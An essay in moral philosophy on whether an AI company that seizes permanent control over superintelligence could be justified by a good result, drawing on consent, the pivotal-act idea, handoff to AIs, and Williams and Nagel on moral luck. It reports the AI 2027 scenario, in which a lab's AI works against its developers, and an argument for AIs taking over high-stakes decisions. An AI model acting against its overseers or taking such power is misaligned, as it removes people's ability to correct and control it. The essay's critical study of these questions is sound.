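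A global vote would better answer the complaint that people were left out of the decision than the complaint that they were put at risk. If two-thirds of the world voted for the company's plan, about 2.7 billion people would not have voted for it, and a vote does not obviously entitle some people to stake the lives of others. Voters can usually correct a mistake at the next election, but they could not do so here. People not yet born would live under the arrangement without having voted on it.

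Hansson's own proposal relies less on individual agreement. In a 2003 paper on risk acceptance, he argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, and all of them benefit from being able to drive. The company's gamble lacks this reciprocity, because hardly anybody else could impose a comparable risk on the company's leaders, and no shared system limited what they could do.

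### The patient nobody asked

Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky heart surgery leaves out the patient's consent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that superintelligence is the only treatment available, since medical research and specialised AI could keep producing cures without it.

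Bostrom answered a similar criticism in an online discussion of his paper, where a reader complained that he let a utilitarian planner schedule the operation and gave the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that somebody can still analyse the trade-offs to help them choose. He treats who should decide about AI as a separate question from which choice would serve people's interests. He also expects less than fully legitimate processes to determine the result anyway, so he is mainly interested in how those involved could improve the result.

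The reply succeeds as a defence of the paper. A cardiologist may calculate a patient's chances without permission, and patients decide better when they know those chances. But the reply does not justify a surgeon who reads the calculation and operates without the patient's consent. Bostrom's prediction that the real process will lack legitimacy is plausible, but a company could not use it to justify bypassing the people it should have asked.

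In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear needed surgery more and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that he had operated skilfully and successfully, but still held that operating without her consent was unlawful. It said that a jury should consider the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith when setting damages. If the same is true morally, the company's success may reduce what it owes people without showing that it was entitled to act.

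### Emergencies and Locke's prerogative

If an unconscious patient will die before anyone can obtain consent, doctors may do what is necessary, including surgery, on the assumption that the patient would agree. In Joel Feinberg's similar example about property, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong overall, but still owes the owner compensation.

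Both examples depend on delay being more dangerous than action, which it isn't in the worked case. If the chance of disaster from waiting were 60% instead of 20%, and the possible agreements kept their relative likelihoods, waiting would be worth 36, compared with 80 for acting alone. The company would then have an argument from necessity that it lacks when waiting is worth 72. It would also need to show that it could not consult anybody in time. A hospital that has known about a patient's condition for ten years cannot wait until she is unconscious and then declare an emergency, and AI companies have been writing about superintelligence for about that long.

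John Locke gave the classic political defence of unauthorised action in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defends what he calls prerogative, the power to act at one's discretion for the public good without the support of the law and sometimes against it. He thinks rulers need this power because legislatures are not always in session, are often too large and slow, and cannot foresee everything. For example, an official may pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke thinks people are right to tolerate such acts when a ruler is plainly acting for the common good.

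In Locke's account, though, the power belongs to a ruler whom the people have already entrusted with government. Owning the biggest fire engine does not give someone that power. A neighbour whose house is pulled down to stop a fire can later ask a legislature for compensation, and the legislature can change the rules before the next fire. But a company that permanently settles who controls advanced AI may leave no independent body able to review what it did.

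Locke was also uneasy about success, observing that the reigns of good princes had always been "most dangerous to the liberties of their people", because later rulers treated what people had allowed a good prince as a right of the office. In the worked case, later rulers would not need to cite a precedent, since they would inherit control along with the arrangement.

### The pivotal act

People worried about AI have had their own version of this argument. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act as a single large action that changes the world enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky, who made the idea prominent, argued that if one group built a powerful AI safely, less careful groups would soon build dangerous ones, so the first group would have to use its AI to prevent that. His usual example, offered as an illustration rather than a plan, was to destroy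 all the world's advanced AI chips.

The argument is serious because asking permission can defeat the purpose. If one laboratory announces a plan to disable everybody's chips, the others will hide theirs or attack first. Seeking a mandate from governments might take years, and on Yudkowsky's assumptions one reckless project in those years could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts those assumptions will find it hard to insist on a vote that leads to extinction. But the argument depends mostly on the premise that a worse actor would have moved first, and that premise needs its own evidence.

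Andrew Critch criticised the idea of a pivotal act in two posts in 2022. The first argues that merely intending such an act does damage, because other groups have reason to fear a laboratory that plans to overpower them. That fear makes them less willing to cooperate on safety and more eager to race. The second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions should bring about the change through many separate actions. This takes more coordination, but Critch thinks it may be more practicable and require less extreme risks.

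This criticism affects the company's figures. Suppose waiting would have had only a 10% chance of disaster if the company had spent the previous years working towards an agreement, but its preparations to act alone frightened its rivals enough to raise that to 20%. On the same assumption about the possible agreements, waiting at 10% would have been worth 81, one point more than acting alone. The company would then have helped to create the conditions that made its gamble look best, and it couldn't claim much credit for reducing a danger it had helped to cause.

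*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same danger between states. It discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race ahead, use part of its lead for safety work, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that it would either accept American terms or could be disarmed without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also give power to dictators at home. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but think it might start if it believed the United States was.

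### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A more radical argument is that losing human control might not be an injustice at all. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with crises that people cannot follow. On this view, the AIs should be able to change their values through moral reflection, so that they don't lock in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century.

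In the post, Bentham's Bulldog makes three replies to the charge of disenfranchising humanity. The first is that human control might disenfranchise far more beings. If digital minds can have experiences, there could be vastly more of them than humans, and people might ignore their interests completely. Under ordinary liberal principles, giving these minds political rights would transfer most decisions to them. The second reply is a compromise in which humans would keep unfettered control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. The third is that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. Societies don't let children vote, and they don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop.

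Using Bostrom's guess that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for each human, Bentham's Bulldog estimates that a handoff to AI could benefit at least billions of beings for every person it disenfranchised. This estimate is meant to settle any remaining doubt, but it counts minds that nobody has yet created, and whether to create them is one of the decisions at issue. Comparing disenfranchised humans to children is also weak, because children get the vote when they grow up and humans under a superior AI never would.

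Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wise AIs with letting an amateur veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But people disagree about what a good future would be, whereas chess players know what counts as winning. Part of the value of a vote is that it lets people settle such disagreements when no expert can prove the answer. This reply would be weaker if there were moral truths and an AI could reliably discover them, though people would still need a way to tell that it had.

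The post is a poor defence of the company in the worked case. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over only after strong evidence that the AIs were aligned, philosophically able, coherent, open to changing their values and successful in lower-stakes work. The routes to a handoff include political rights and negotiated deals. To prevent a power grab, Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project or requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. An early handoff should also be reversible through a legal process. A company that acted alone, permanently and with a 20% risk of disaster would break most of these conditions.

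### Benevolent rule as domination

Republican political philosophers would object even if the rulers were wise and kind. *Republican* here refers to an old tradition of thought about freedom, not the American party. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that the tradition's modern defenders think the usual idea of freedom as the absence of interference misses an important kind of unfreedom. The standard example is a slave whose gentle master never gives an order. The master doesn't interfere with the slave but could at any time, so the slave lives at his mercy.

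Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, calls this condition domination. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies his test to a superintelligent authority. The test is whether the authority has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in people's lives, and good behaviour does not remove that capacity. A central bank also makes important decisions without a vote, but legislators can change its mandate and sometimes do. A legal power to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if people could not exercise it in practice. The usual republican remedy is to reform an institution or replace its officials, which does not help when the problem is the difference in ability between the rulers and the ruled.

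On this view, the wrong continues for as long as the arrangement lasts, even if the outcome is good. If the company's leaders, or an AI they control, can permanently overrule everyone else, they dominate people even while using that power well. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. By their standard, people would lose little freedom if the company's AI would almost certainly never mistreat anyone. The company could add that the value of 100 already allows for any loss of freedom, so counting domination separately would count that loss twice. Republicans can answer that each person can demand from every other not to be anyone's subject, and that other people's prosperity does not make up for being denied this. I find this answer more persuasive for a permanent arrangement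 than for a temporary one, because a low chance of abuse in any one year can become substantial over centuries.

The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows what benevolent rule by a few people might look like. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its most advanced AI is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The government then merges the leading American projects, and control passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its members discuss whether the AI should serve everyone equally and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoid deciding.

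The results are very good in many ways. New AIs turn out to be safe, there is no war with China, diseases have cures, and a basic income helps end poverty even in developing countries. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to a group of experts and says Congress would be too slow. In a note on an earlier stage of the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the White House and the company. By 2030 countries have joined a world government that is officially part of the United Nations but obviously under American control.

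The committee has a partial mandate at best. American voters elected the President, although not for this purpose, and nobody elected the executives or asked the rest of the world. The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair although it could have rigged it, so in republican terms Americans at that point live under a gentle master. *AI 2027* predicts that the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use it to end democracy, and describes both as plausible. Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, therefore slightly overstate the outcome when they say that the scenario ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

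The authors do not recommend this ending. They say they prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the actions in either branch, and they think the slowdown branch makes optimistic assumptions about making AI safe. They call the ending their best guess at how people might "muddle through" with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They also say that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

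*AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario published in July 2026, sets out their recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan that spreads the technology's power widely and keeps the process reversible until superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what its authors recommend. The plan would give many more people a part in the decision, but only if the governments reach an agreement, which they have not yet done.

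## Williams's Gauguin: can success alone justify a choice?

A company can admit that nobody gave it permission to gamble and still claim that success justified the gamble. The best-known argument that success can justify a choice is in Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", published in 1976 and revised in 1981. Information Philosopher reproduces the later version. Its main example is a painter who leaves his family, and Williams was careful to limit how much the painter's success could justify. Those limits also apply when the argument is used to defend a company.

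### A painter leaves his family

Williams calls his painter Gauguin but does not limit himself to the facts about the real Paul Gauguin. *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* points out that the man in the example has the features of a character whom Somerset Maugham modelled on the real painter for his novel *The Moon and Sixpence*. Williams's Gauguin cares about his family and knows that leaving will be hard on them. He goes to Tahiti anyway, because he thinks he can really be a painter only there. Williams sets aside a Gauguin who feels no obligations to anyone, because that man would not see himself as taking a moral risk.

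Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed, because he is betting on a talent he has not yet clearly shown. Williams concludes that only success can justify him. Success would give Gauguin a basis for thinking that he was justified, which he would lack if he failed. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, notes that this claim concerns what Gauguin is in a position to think, which is subtler than saying that success makes the choice right.

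Gauguin would have struggled to justify himself by a moral rule before he left. If a rule allowed great artists to neglect their families, he could not have applied it, because he didn't know whether he was a great artist. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks a rule for people who are *reasonably* convinced would be, if anything, worse, and asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

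Utilitarians, who judge acts by the good they produce, can say afterwards that it is better that Gauguin left. Williams replies that this means little more than that it is better that it happened, which does not help describe or justify Gauguin's decision. On standard versions of utilitarianism, the decision would also seem to get better the more popular his paintings became.

Williams allows that in some cases a successful Gauguin may have known all along that he would succeed, however uncertain he felt. But people can call his conviction knowledge only after he has succeeded, so this could not have helped him tell it from a fool's conviction when he made his choice.

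The justification is therefore retrospective, available only through what happens after the choice. This conflicts with the evidence-relative standard, under which a decision is already right or wrong when someone makes it. Williams explains the conflict by looking at why people care whether they decided well. A card player who loses a well-played hand can be satisfied with the decision because the same play will be right next time. On this account, being satisfied with one's reasoning means finding nothing in it to change for later cases. Gauguin has no later cases, so if he turns out to have no talent, it will hardly console him that he estimated his chances sensibly.

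The lack of a next time explains only why good reasoning may be little comfort to the person who did it. Other people can still assess the reasoning. A doctor who treated only one patient in her life could still prescribe the wrong drug on the evidence she had. The same argument seems to fit the company in the worked case, which will not face its choice again either, but other people can assess its reasoning too.

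### Two ways to fail

In Williams's view, the failure of Gauguin's project proves him wrong only if Gauguin himself has failed. If he were injured on the way to Tahiti and never painted again, he would have no paintings to set against his family's loss. But the injury would not show that he was wrong about himself, and he would never find out whether he was. If he instead painted for years and produced nothing good, he would learn that he was wrong.

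Williams distinguishes intrinsic luck, which belongs to the project itself, from extrinsic luck, which comes from outside it. Gauguin's talent is intrinsic luck, and his safe arrival is extrinsic luck. He needs both kinds of luck for his choice to be justified, but only a lack of talent would show that it was unjustified. If he were injured on the way, his choice would be neither justified nor shown to be unjustified.

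Wojtowicz (2018), in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, illustrates the distinction with football. Torino and Manchester United each had a successful side until an air disaster killed or injured many of its players. The Dutch national team of the 1970s should have won a major championship but didn't, because it lost important matches. The disasters had nothing to do with football, whereas the Dutch failed at what they were trying to do. Wojtowicz admits that the line is vague. For instance, it is hard to say on which side a footballer's career-ending injury falls.

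Gauguin's intrinsic luck lies mostly in himself, but in Williams's other example, from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, it also lies in other people. Anna leaves her husband for her lover, Vronsky, and remains conscious of what this does to others, above all her son. She might have been able to live with that if things had gone better. But the relationship has to carry too much weight, for reasons that lie in Vronsky and the society around them as well as in her, and Williams says her hopes were "not just negated, but refuted". If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without failing in this way. If he had killed himself, Williams would have counted that as an intrinsic failure.

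*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* objects that a success is not lucky when it results from conditions internal to the project: "There is no internal luck." Williams would reply that Gauguin's talent was luck relative to his deliberations, since he didn't know when he left whether he had it. Part of this dispute is about the word "luck". Both views credit Gauguin with the good paintings that come from his talent, but not with calm seas on the voyage.

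### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Williams uses regret to explain why success and failure leave Gauguin in such different positions. Anyone can regret an event by thinking how much better it would have been otherwise. Agent-regret is the regret a person feels about their own actions, even when they were not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from a passenger in the cab. People will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who let himself be comforted too easily.

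Agent-regret also affects what people do. The driver may want to make some kind of amends, even if nothing he does can repair the loss. Williams suggests a test for telling this wish apart from a mere willingness to pay: whether the driver would still feel uneasy if an insurance company had already compensated the victim. If he would not, he regarded the damage as a cost that somebody had to bear, much as an onlooker might. Whether he can decently see it that way depends on what was lost. Wojtowicz gives the milder case of a woman who accidentally smashes a friend's vase and is perfectly content once the insurers have paid. Even then, the friend might reasonably expect an apology.

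Unlike the lorry driver, who wishes he had acted otherwise, Gauguin wishes this only if he fails. If he succeeds, painting gives his life much of its meaning, and he judges his decision from the standpoint of that life. He may still regret what he did to his family, but Williams thinks Gauguin cannot both welcome the outcome and, at the most basic level, regret the decision. In that sense, success can justify the decision for him.

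Nagel denied that this was a moral justification. Williams was prepared to concede the label but doubted that it mattered much. In a 1993 postscript, he proposed using "ethics" for any scheme that uses informal sanctions and absorbed dispositions to regulate people's dealings with one another. He kept "morality" for one local version, which insists on resisting luck and on expressing its conclusions as obligations. Lang quotes him asking what comfort a man shunned and despised by everyone, himself included, would take from learning that these reactions are not moral ones. He also repeated there that people's involvement in what they do goes beyond how well they reasoned beforehand. According to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he thought this was true of agency in general and that Gauguin was only a dramatic instance.

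### What the justification could consist in

It is still unclear what Gauguin has gained. His family can go on reproaching him, and he may go on caring about them. Lang examines six readings of the justification, based on four ideas, and finds problems with all six.

On the simplest reading, the value of the paintings justifies what Gauguin did. This explains why good intentions are not enough and why other people might be glad he went. But then failing to produce any paintings would count against his decision equally, whether the cause was an injury or a lack of talent. This reading also leaves out Anna, whose happiness would have added little to anyone's life but her own and Vronsky's. A company that points only to a good result is relying on this reading, so it cannot claim Williams's support.

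Perhaps Gauguin is justified because he has become the person he set out to be. This explanation also covers Anna's case, and it fits what Williams wrote elsewhere about the importance of people's own projects. Lang objects by imagining a second painter, who would find complete fulfilment in spending his days painting badly. This man needs no talent and doesn't have to wait to learn whether he will succeed, so success and luck no longer matter, though the case was supposed to depend on them.

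Two of Lang's readings rely on the absence of regret. In one, Gauguin knows when he leaves that he will regret it only if he fails. Lang doubts that anyone can know this in advance, and suspects that a man who was sure of it would already have given up on his family. In the other, Gauguin finds later that, because he succeeded, he does not regret leaving. But a lack of regret is weak evidence that someone chose well. Lang cites the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's discussion of a girl of fourteen who has a child, knowing that the child will grow up in hard circumstances because she is so young. If she comes to love him, she will be unable to regret having had him. Anyone could have predicted that at the start, and it does not show that she made the right decision.

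Lang thinks the most promising idea is that success changes the standpoint from which Gauguin judges his choice. Before he leaves, nothing has yet vindicated his goal, and even he finds the way he pursues it morally troubling. Once he is living as a painter, he can endorse both. A more refined version adds that the new standpoint replaces the old one, so he has reason not to regret, all things considered, how he treated his family. Both versions explain why a lack of talent is worse than an injury, because a painter with no talent learns that there was never such a standpoint for him to reach.

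But people's standpoints can also change for the worse. Lang imagines another Gauguin, who paints for years with little result, feels disappointed, and then decides that the attempt was worthwhile in itself. His standpoint has changed although his painting did not succeed. Even when the paintings are good, a defender of ordinary morality can say that Gauguin is still subject to its demands and has just stopped caring about them as he once did. Similarly, a founder who seized control is not justified just because he no longer sees anything wrong with it. The objection is especially serious in his case, since years of holding power can change a person's standpoint at least as thoroughly as years of painting.

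### Being unable to regret a choice

In "Luck and Identity" (*Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, 2008), Dan-Cohen agrees with Williams that a successful Gauguin cannot coherently regret leaving, but denies that this gives him any justification.

On Dan-Cohen's account, people's main projects in life partly make them who they are. Suppose Gauguin's alternative had been to stay in France and work as a bank teller. If the successful painter wished he had done that, he would be wishing that somebody else had existed in his place. A failed Gauguin can wish for a different life without wishing that he had never existed, because not being a painter is seldom a project that defines anyone.

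Dan-Cohen then describes a lifelong swindler who realises in old age how nasty and wasteful his life has been. Swindling defined him as painting defined Gauguin, so he cannot coherently wish that he had lived honestly. Hardly anyone would say that this inability justifies him, and he need not approve of his life either. Likewise, Gauguin may be unable to regret his choice and still judge that it harmed other people without justification.

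The premise about identity is open to doubt. People often say they wish they had chosen another career, and they seem to be talking about themselves. If that wish is coherent, Gauguin can also coherently wish he had chosen differently, and Williams loses the test that was meant to separate success from failure. If it is incoherent, the swindler passes the test along with the painter. Williams could drop the claim about identity and base the test on what gives a person's life its meaning, but a swindler who loved his work and never repented would pass that too.

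Wallace's book *The View from Here* deals with the same attitudes, which *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) describes as responses to things no one can affect any longer. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that if affirming a project unconditionally means affirming everything that made it possible, then people who affirm a valuable project may also have to affirm the injustice behind it. A founder who got a good arrangement by shutting everyone else out, and was wholeheartedly glad of it, might be in this position. The gladness would be understandable, but it would not justify shutting them out.

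### From the painter to the founder

Suppose the company in the worked case has a founder who designed the arrangement, decided to impose it, and has built a life around making it succeed. The result is good, but whether it is the founder's success depends on why it turned out well.

The arrangement may have gone well because it was wisely designed. Perhaps it divided power sensibly, restrained the founder's successors, and survived problems that would have wrecked a cruder scheme. If so, the founder's judgment played the same role in the project as Gauguin's talent did in his, and any luck involved was intrinsic. Or the AI may have happened to be easy to align, so that getting it to do what its developers intended took little skill and almost any design would have worked. In that case the success was not due to the founder's judgment, even though the founder was in charge.

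Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 75% chance the AI is easy to align, in which case the arrangement goes well however the founder designs it. If the AI is difficult to align, the design has a 20% chance of working. The total chance of success is then 75% plus 5% (20% of the remaining 25%), which gives the 80% in the worked case. Fifteen of every sixteen successes would be due to an easy AI, and one to the founder's design.

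Anna's case complicates the classification, because the nature of the AI is more closely tied to the project than a shipwreck is to painting. If the plan was to govern through an AI that reliably did as intended, an AI that nobody could align would refute the plan, much as life with Vronsky refuted Anna's hopes. Easy alignment may therefore count as intrinsic luck while having little to do with the founder's abilities. Williams separates what is intrinsic to a project from what depends on the person pursuing it, and says the two only roughly coincide even for Gauguin. For the founder to earn credit, the success must depend on the founder's own abilities as well as being intrinsic to the project.

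Extrinsic failure is easier to picture. If an earthquake destroyed the company's data centres before the arrangement took effect, the founder could truthfully say that nobody would ever know whether it would have worked. Sabotage by a frightened rival would be harder to classify, because a company that prepares to act alone can expect to frighten its rivals.

Gauguin and the founder also differ in how much they could have known. Williams's argument starts from a choice that nobody can properly assess in advance, which is why it sounds absurd for Gauguin to consult professors of art. The company, however, could sensibly show its safety evidence to outside researchers. The worked case even includes estimates, on which acting is better by eight points. If those estimates were sound, the founder could call the decision reasonable without waiting for success. Otherwise, the founder cannot plead,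 as Gauguin might, that nobody could have done better.

### What does not carry over

Williams thinks that even if Gauguin succeeds, he may have no way to justify himself to his family, and success gives him no right to have them accept what he says. Similarly, Williams argues that the public may have good reason to approve of what a politician did and of the result, while people the politician has "cheated, used or injured" still have justified complaints. These people may properly refuse the politician's justification, and Williams thinks it would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture.

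This division of opinion requires bystanders, people whom the choice did not wrong. Gauguin wronged a few people, and everyone else was free to enjoy the paintings. But the company took a decision away from the whole world, so nobody outside the company can accept its justification as a bystander. The people with the most reason to be glad of the result also have the complaint.

Williams's central claim is about what someone can think of their own life. If the arrangement succeeds, the founder may be able to look back without feeling that the choice was a disastrous error, and that could matter a great deal to them. But that gives the other eight billion people no reason to accept the founder's authority. It is also unclear how a company could use the argument on its own behalf, since a company has no life to look back on.

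The projects are also very different. Gauguin wanted to paint, and his family suffered because he went elsewhere to do it. Once he had gone, he was not in charge of them, and they could try to make a life without him. The founder's project is to decide how the people it wrongs will live, so even a more considerate founder could not carry it out and leave them a say. Gauguin's success changes only his own standpoint, whereas a permanent arrangement would shape the outlook of everyone who grew up under it, including the people who would later judge the founder.

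Williams says his painter is unlike a politician, whose justification depends on what people want done, what system of government they want, and whom they want working in it. The founder is much more like the politician. The company did not ask people whether they wanted this system or wanted the founder to run it, and even a very good result does not show that they did.

The essay's closest example to the founder's case is a trustee who puts infants' money into a high-risk investment that would be permissible with the trustee's own money. All the profits will go to the infants, but the trustee is still open to criticism for taking the risk with their money. According to Williams, "success itself will not remove, or start to remove, that objection". The same objection applies to the treasurer who bet the village hall's roof money on a horse, however good the new roof is.

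Williams's trustee goes wrong by choosing a risky strategy, whereas in the worked case acting was no more likely than waiting to end in disaster. A trustee choosing between two investments with those prospects might reasonably take the one with the higher expected return. But a trustee has been given authority to invest, while the founder is more like a stranger who gets into the infants' account, invests the money competently and leaves them better off. The infants may decide not to complain, but the stranger still had no right to invest their money.

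### What a founder can still claim

The idea that success justifies a choice is still partly right. A founder whose arrangement worked because of its design was right about something very difficult, and can honestly think so. If the design had failed, the founder would have had only the harm to look back on. Williams also thinks that anyone with reason to be glad that Gauguin succeeded has reason to be glad that he tried. People living well under the arrangement might feel the same about the founder, but being glad of the result does not mean they authorised it.

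None of this would excuse the founder from agent-regret. If the lorry driver is rightly troubled by an accident he could not have prevented, the founder should be troubled by having deliberately taken a choice away from everyone. Suppose the arrangement pays everybody a generous income, and the founder feels the payments have settled the matter. By Williams's insurance test, the founder is then treating the loss as one that money can cover, which is a strange way to regard people's loss of any say in who controls the world's most powerful technology. A founder who felt the loss as something they had done to people would want to give back whatever control the arrangement still allowed.

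## Nagel's argument: does blame depend on how things turn out?

In Williams's account, success gives Gauguin a justification that he can accept himself but can't expect his family to accept. In his reply, Nagel objected that Gauguin's feeling of being justified need not have anything to do with morality. If success could justify Gauguin morally, anyone could have said before he left that leaving would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't. Nagel thought Williams had not shown that this was true of Gauguin, but believed that success sometimes works this way in politics. His argument is therefore more useful to a company than Williams's, because other people would also have to accept a moral verdict.

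### Revolutions and the Munich agreement

In December 1825, a group of Russian officers known as the Decembrists persuaded their troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I, but the revolt failed. Nagel says that if they had overthrown the tsar and established a constitutional government, they would be heroes. Instead, he says, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered.

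Nagel imagines the American Revolution failing and ending in bloodshed and harsher repression. Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, and they might have gone to the scaffold without regretting it. But they would also have had to blame themselves for the suffering it caused other Americans. He adds in passing that peaceful reform might eventually have succeeded.

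His other example is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who agreed at Munich in 1938 that Hitler could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but that good luck would have kept his decision from becoming the great moral disaster for which people remember him.

Nagel accepts that we can also judge these decisions by what people could have known at the time. But he thinks that when someone makes such a decision, "how things turn out determines what he has done". On the morning of the revolt, a Decembrist could not know whether he was freeing Russia or leading his men to ruin.

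Nagel argues that people who judge by results can say in advance what their verdict would be for each outcome, so they are not just reacting to the news. A parent who has left a baby in the bath with the tap running knows, while rushing upstairs, that they were merely careless if the baby is safe but have done something awful if the baby has drowned. A revolutionary can likewise know beforehand that he will be responsible for a great deal of pointless suffering if he fails and justified if he succeeds. A bystander could say the same, so the verdict does not depend on how the revolutionary feels about his life once he has won.

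In cases of negligence, such as the bath, a bad result increases the blame for something that was already wrong. Nagel suggests that culpability corresponds to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this formula correctly clears a careful driver who kills someone by pure accident, but it also clears a reckless driver who hits nobody. Nagel thinks the reckless driver should still blame himself slightly, so some blame must attach to the fault alone. With revolutions, however, he thinks the result can change the verdict from negative to positive. A company that wants vindication needs this stronger claim, because a reduction in blame would not be enough.

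Nagel argues that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them right. He gives no test for identifying such acts. In a note, he calls *Humanism and Terror*, Maurice Merleau-Ponty's 1947 book on justification by history, "fascinating but morally repellent".

### On which side of the limit does the company fall?

If some gambles are too risky for any result to justify, the limit makes more sense when it applies to the risk an act adds. In the worked case, the company's gamble carried a 20% chance of permanent disaster for eight billion people, which sounds like exactly what Nagel had in mind. But waiting carried the same risk, so acting added none. If that level of risk alone put a choice beyond justification, nothing the company chose could have been justified.

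The company decided for everyone without asking, and perhaps that made its gamble too bad in itself for a good outcome to justify. But Nagel's revolutionary doesn't have a mandate either. People under an authoritarian regime cannot vote on whether to overthrow it, and the Decembrists did not consult the Russian peasantry. If the lack of a mandate always ruled out justification by a good outcome, Nagel would have to withdraw his favourable verdict on successful revolutions.

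The company's case still differs from the revolutionary's in two ways. The revolutionary attacks a government that already denies people a say, and may hope to give them one, whereas the company makes other people's ongoing negotiations pointless. Later generations can also amend or overthrow a revolutionary constitution, but the company's arrangement is permanent. These differences are a good reason to place the company beyond the limit even if many revolutionaries are not.

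If success could justify the gamble, the company could have announced on the day that the gamble would turn out to have been justified if the plan worked and unforgivable if it failed. Any rival with a similar estimate could have made the same announcement, and so could the village hall's treasurer before betting the hall's money. It sounds absurd coming from the treasurer, because being able to state a verdict in advance doesn't make it true. The money belonged to other people, and the treasurer could have asked them first.

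Suppose also the company's chance of success had been 5% instead of 80%, and it had succeeded anyway. The result would still be worth 100. If a good result were enough, the 5% gamble would be just as justified as the 80% one, but anyone who accepts that some acts are too risky has to deny this. Whether a gamble is too risky therefore depends on facts that hold when someone makes the choice, and so does whether it is too bad in itself. A company that appeals to Nagel must first show, without mentioning the result, that its gamble was the kind of act that success could justify. It would have to defend the risk it took, its reasons for not waiting and its failure to ask, which it hoped its success would spare it from doing.

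Nagel is uneasy about his conclusion. He admits that holding people responsible for what they could not control resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for harm even when they were not at fault, and that this "seems irrational as a moral position". He ends by saying the problem of moral luck has, in a sense, no solution.

### Two companies and Zimmerman's distinction

Many philosophers think the problem can be solved by denying that results affect blame. We can test their arguments by comparing the lucky company with an identical one whose gamble ended in disaster. The two must belong to separate possible histories, because two companies cannot both permanently settle who controls advanced AI in the same world.

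If the decision was entirely right, neither company is to blame, so there is no blame for luck to increase or reduce. The dispute matters only if both companies did something wrong, such as deciding for everyone without asking, so we will assume that they did.

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what people are responsible for (the scope of their responsibility) from how responsible they are (its degree). Hartman's *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* illustrates the distinction with two drunk drivers. Killer swerves, hits the kerb and kills a pedestrian. Merely Reckless swerves in the same way, but nobody is there. Only Killer is responsible for a death, yet on Zimmerman's view the two drivers deserve the same amount of blame. By the same reasoning, the unlucky company is responsible for a ruined world and the lucky company for a good one, but they are equally blameworthy.

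This explains why it seems natural to say the two companies did different things. But if luck cannot affect how blameworthy people are, it is hard to see why this should apply only to luck in results. Hartman adds a character called Works Tonight, who would have driven home drunk from the same party if her employer had not called her in to work. Zimmerman accepts that she is as blameworthy as the other two, even though there is nothing in particular she is responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of George, who shoots Henry, and Georg, who would have shot Henrik for insulting him but was deaf and never heard the insults. According to Zimmerman, Georg is just as responsible as George.

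On this view, a rival company that would have acted if its model had been six months more advanced is as blameworthy as the company that did act. Some people may accept that, but the same would be true of a dentist who would have made the same choice if she had somehow ended up running an AI laboratory. Rik Peels tries to avoid this conclusion by counting only what could easily have happened, which would probably include the rival and exclude the dentist. Hartman answers that this line has no basis in fairness, since the dentist had no more control than the rival over how close she came to having the opportunity.

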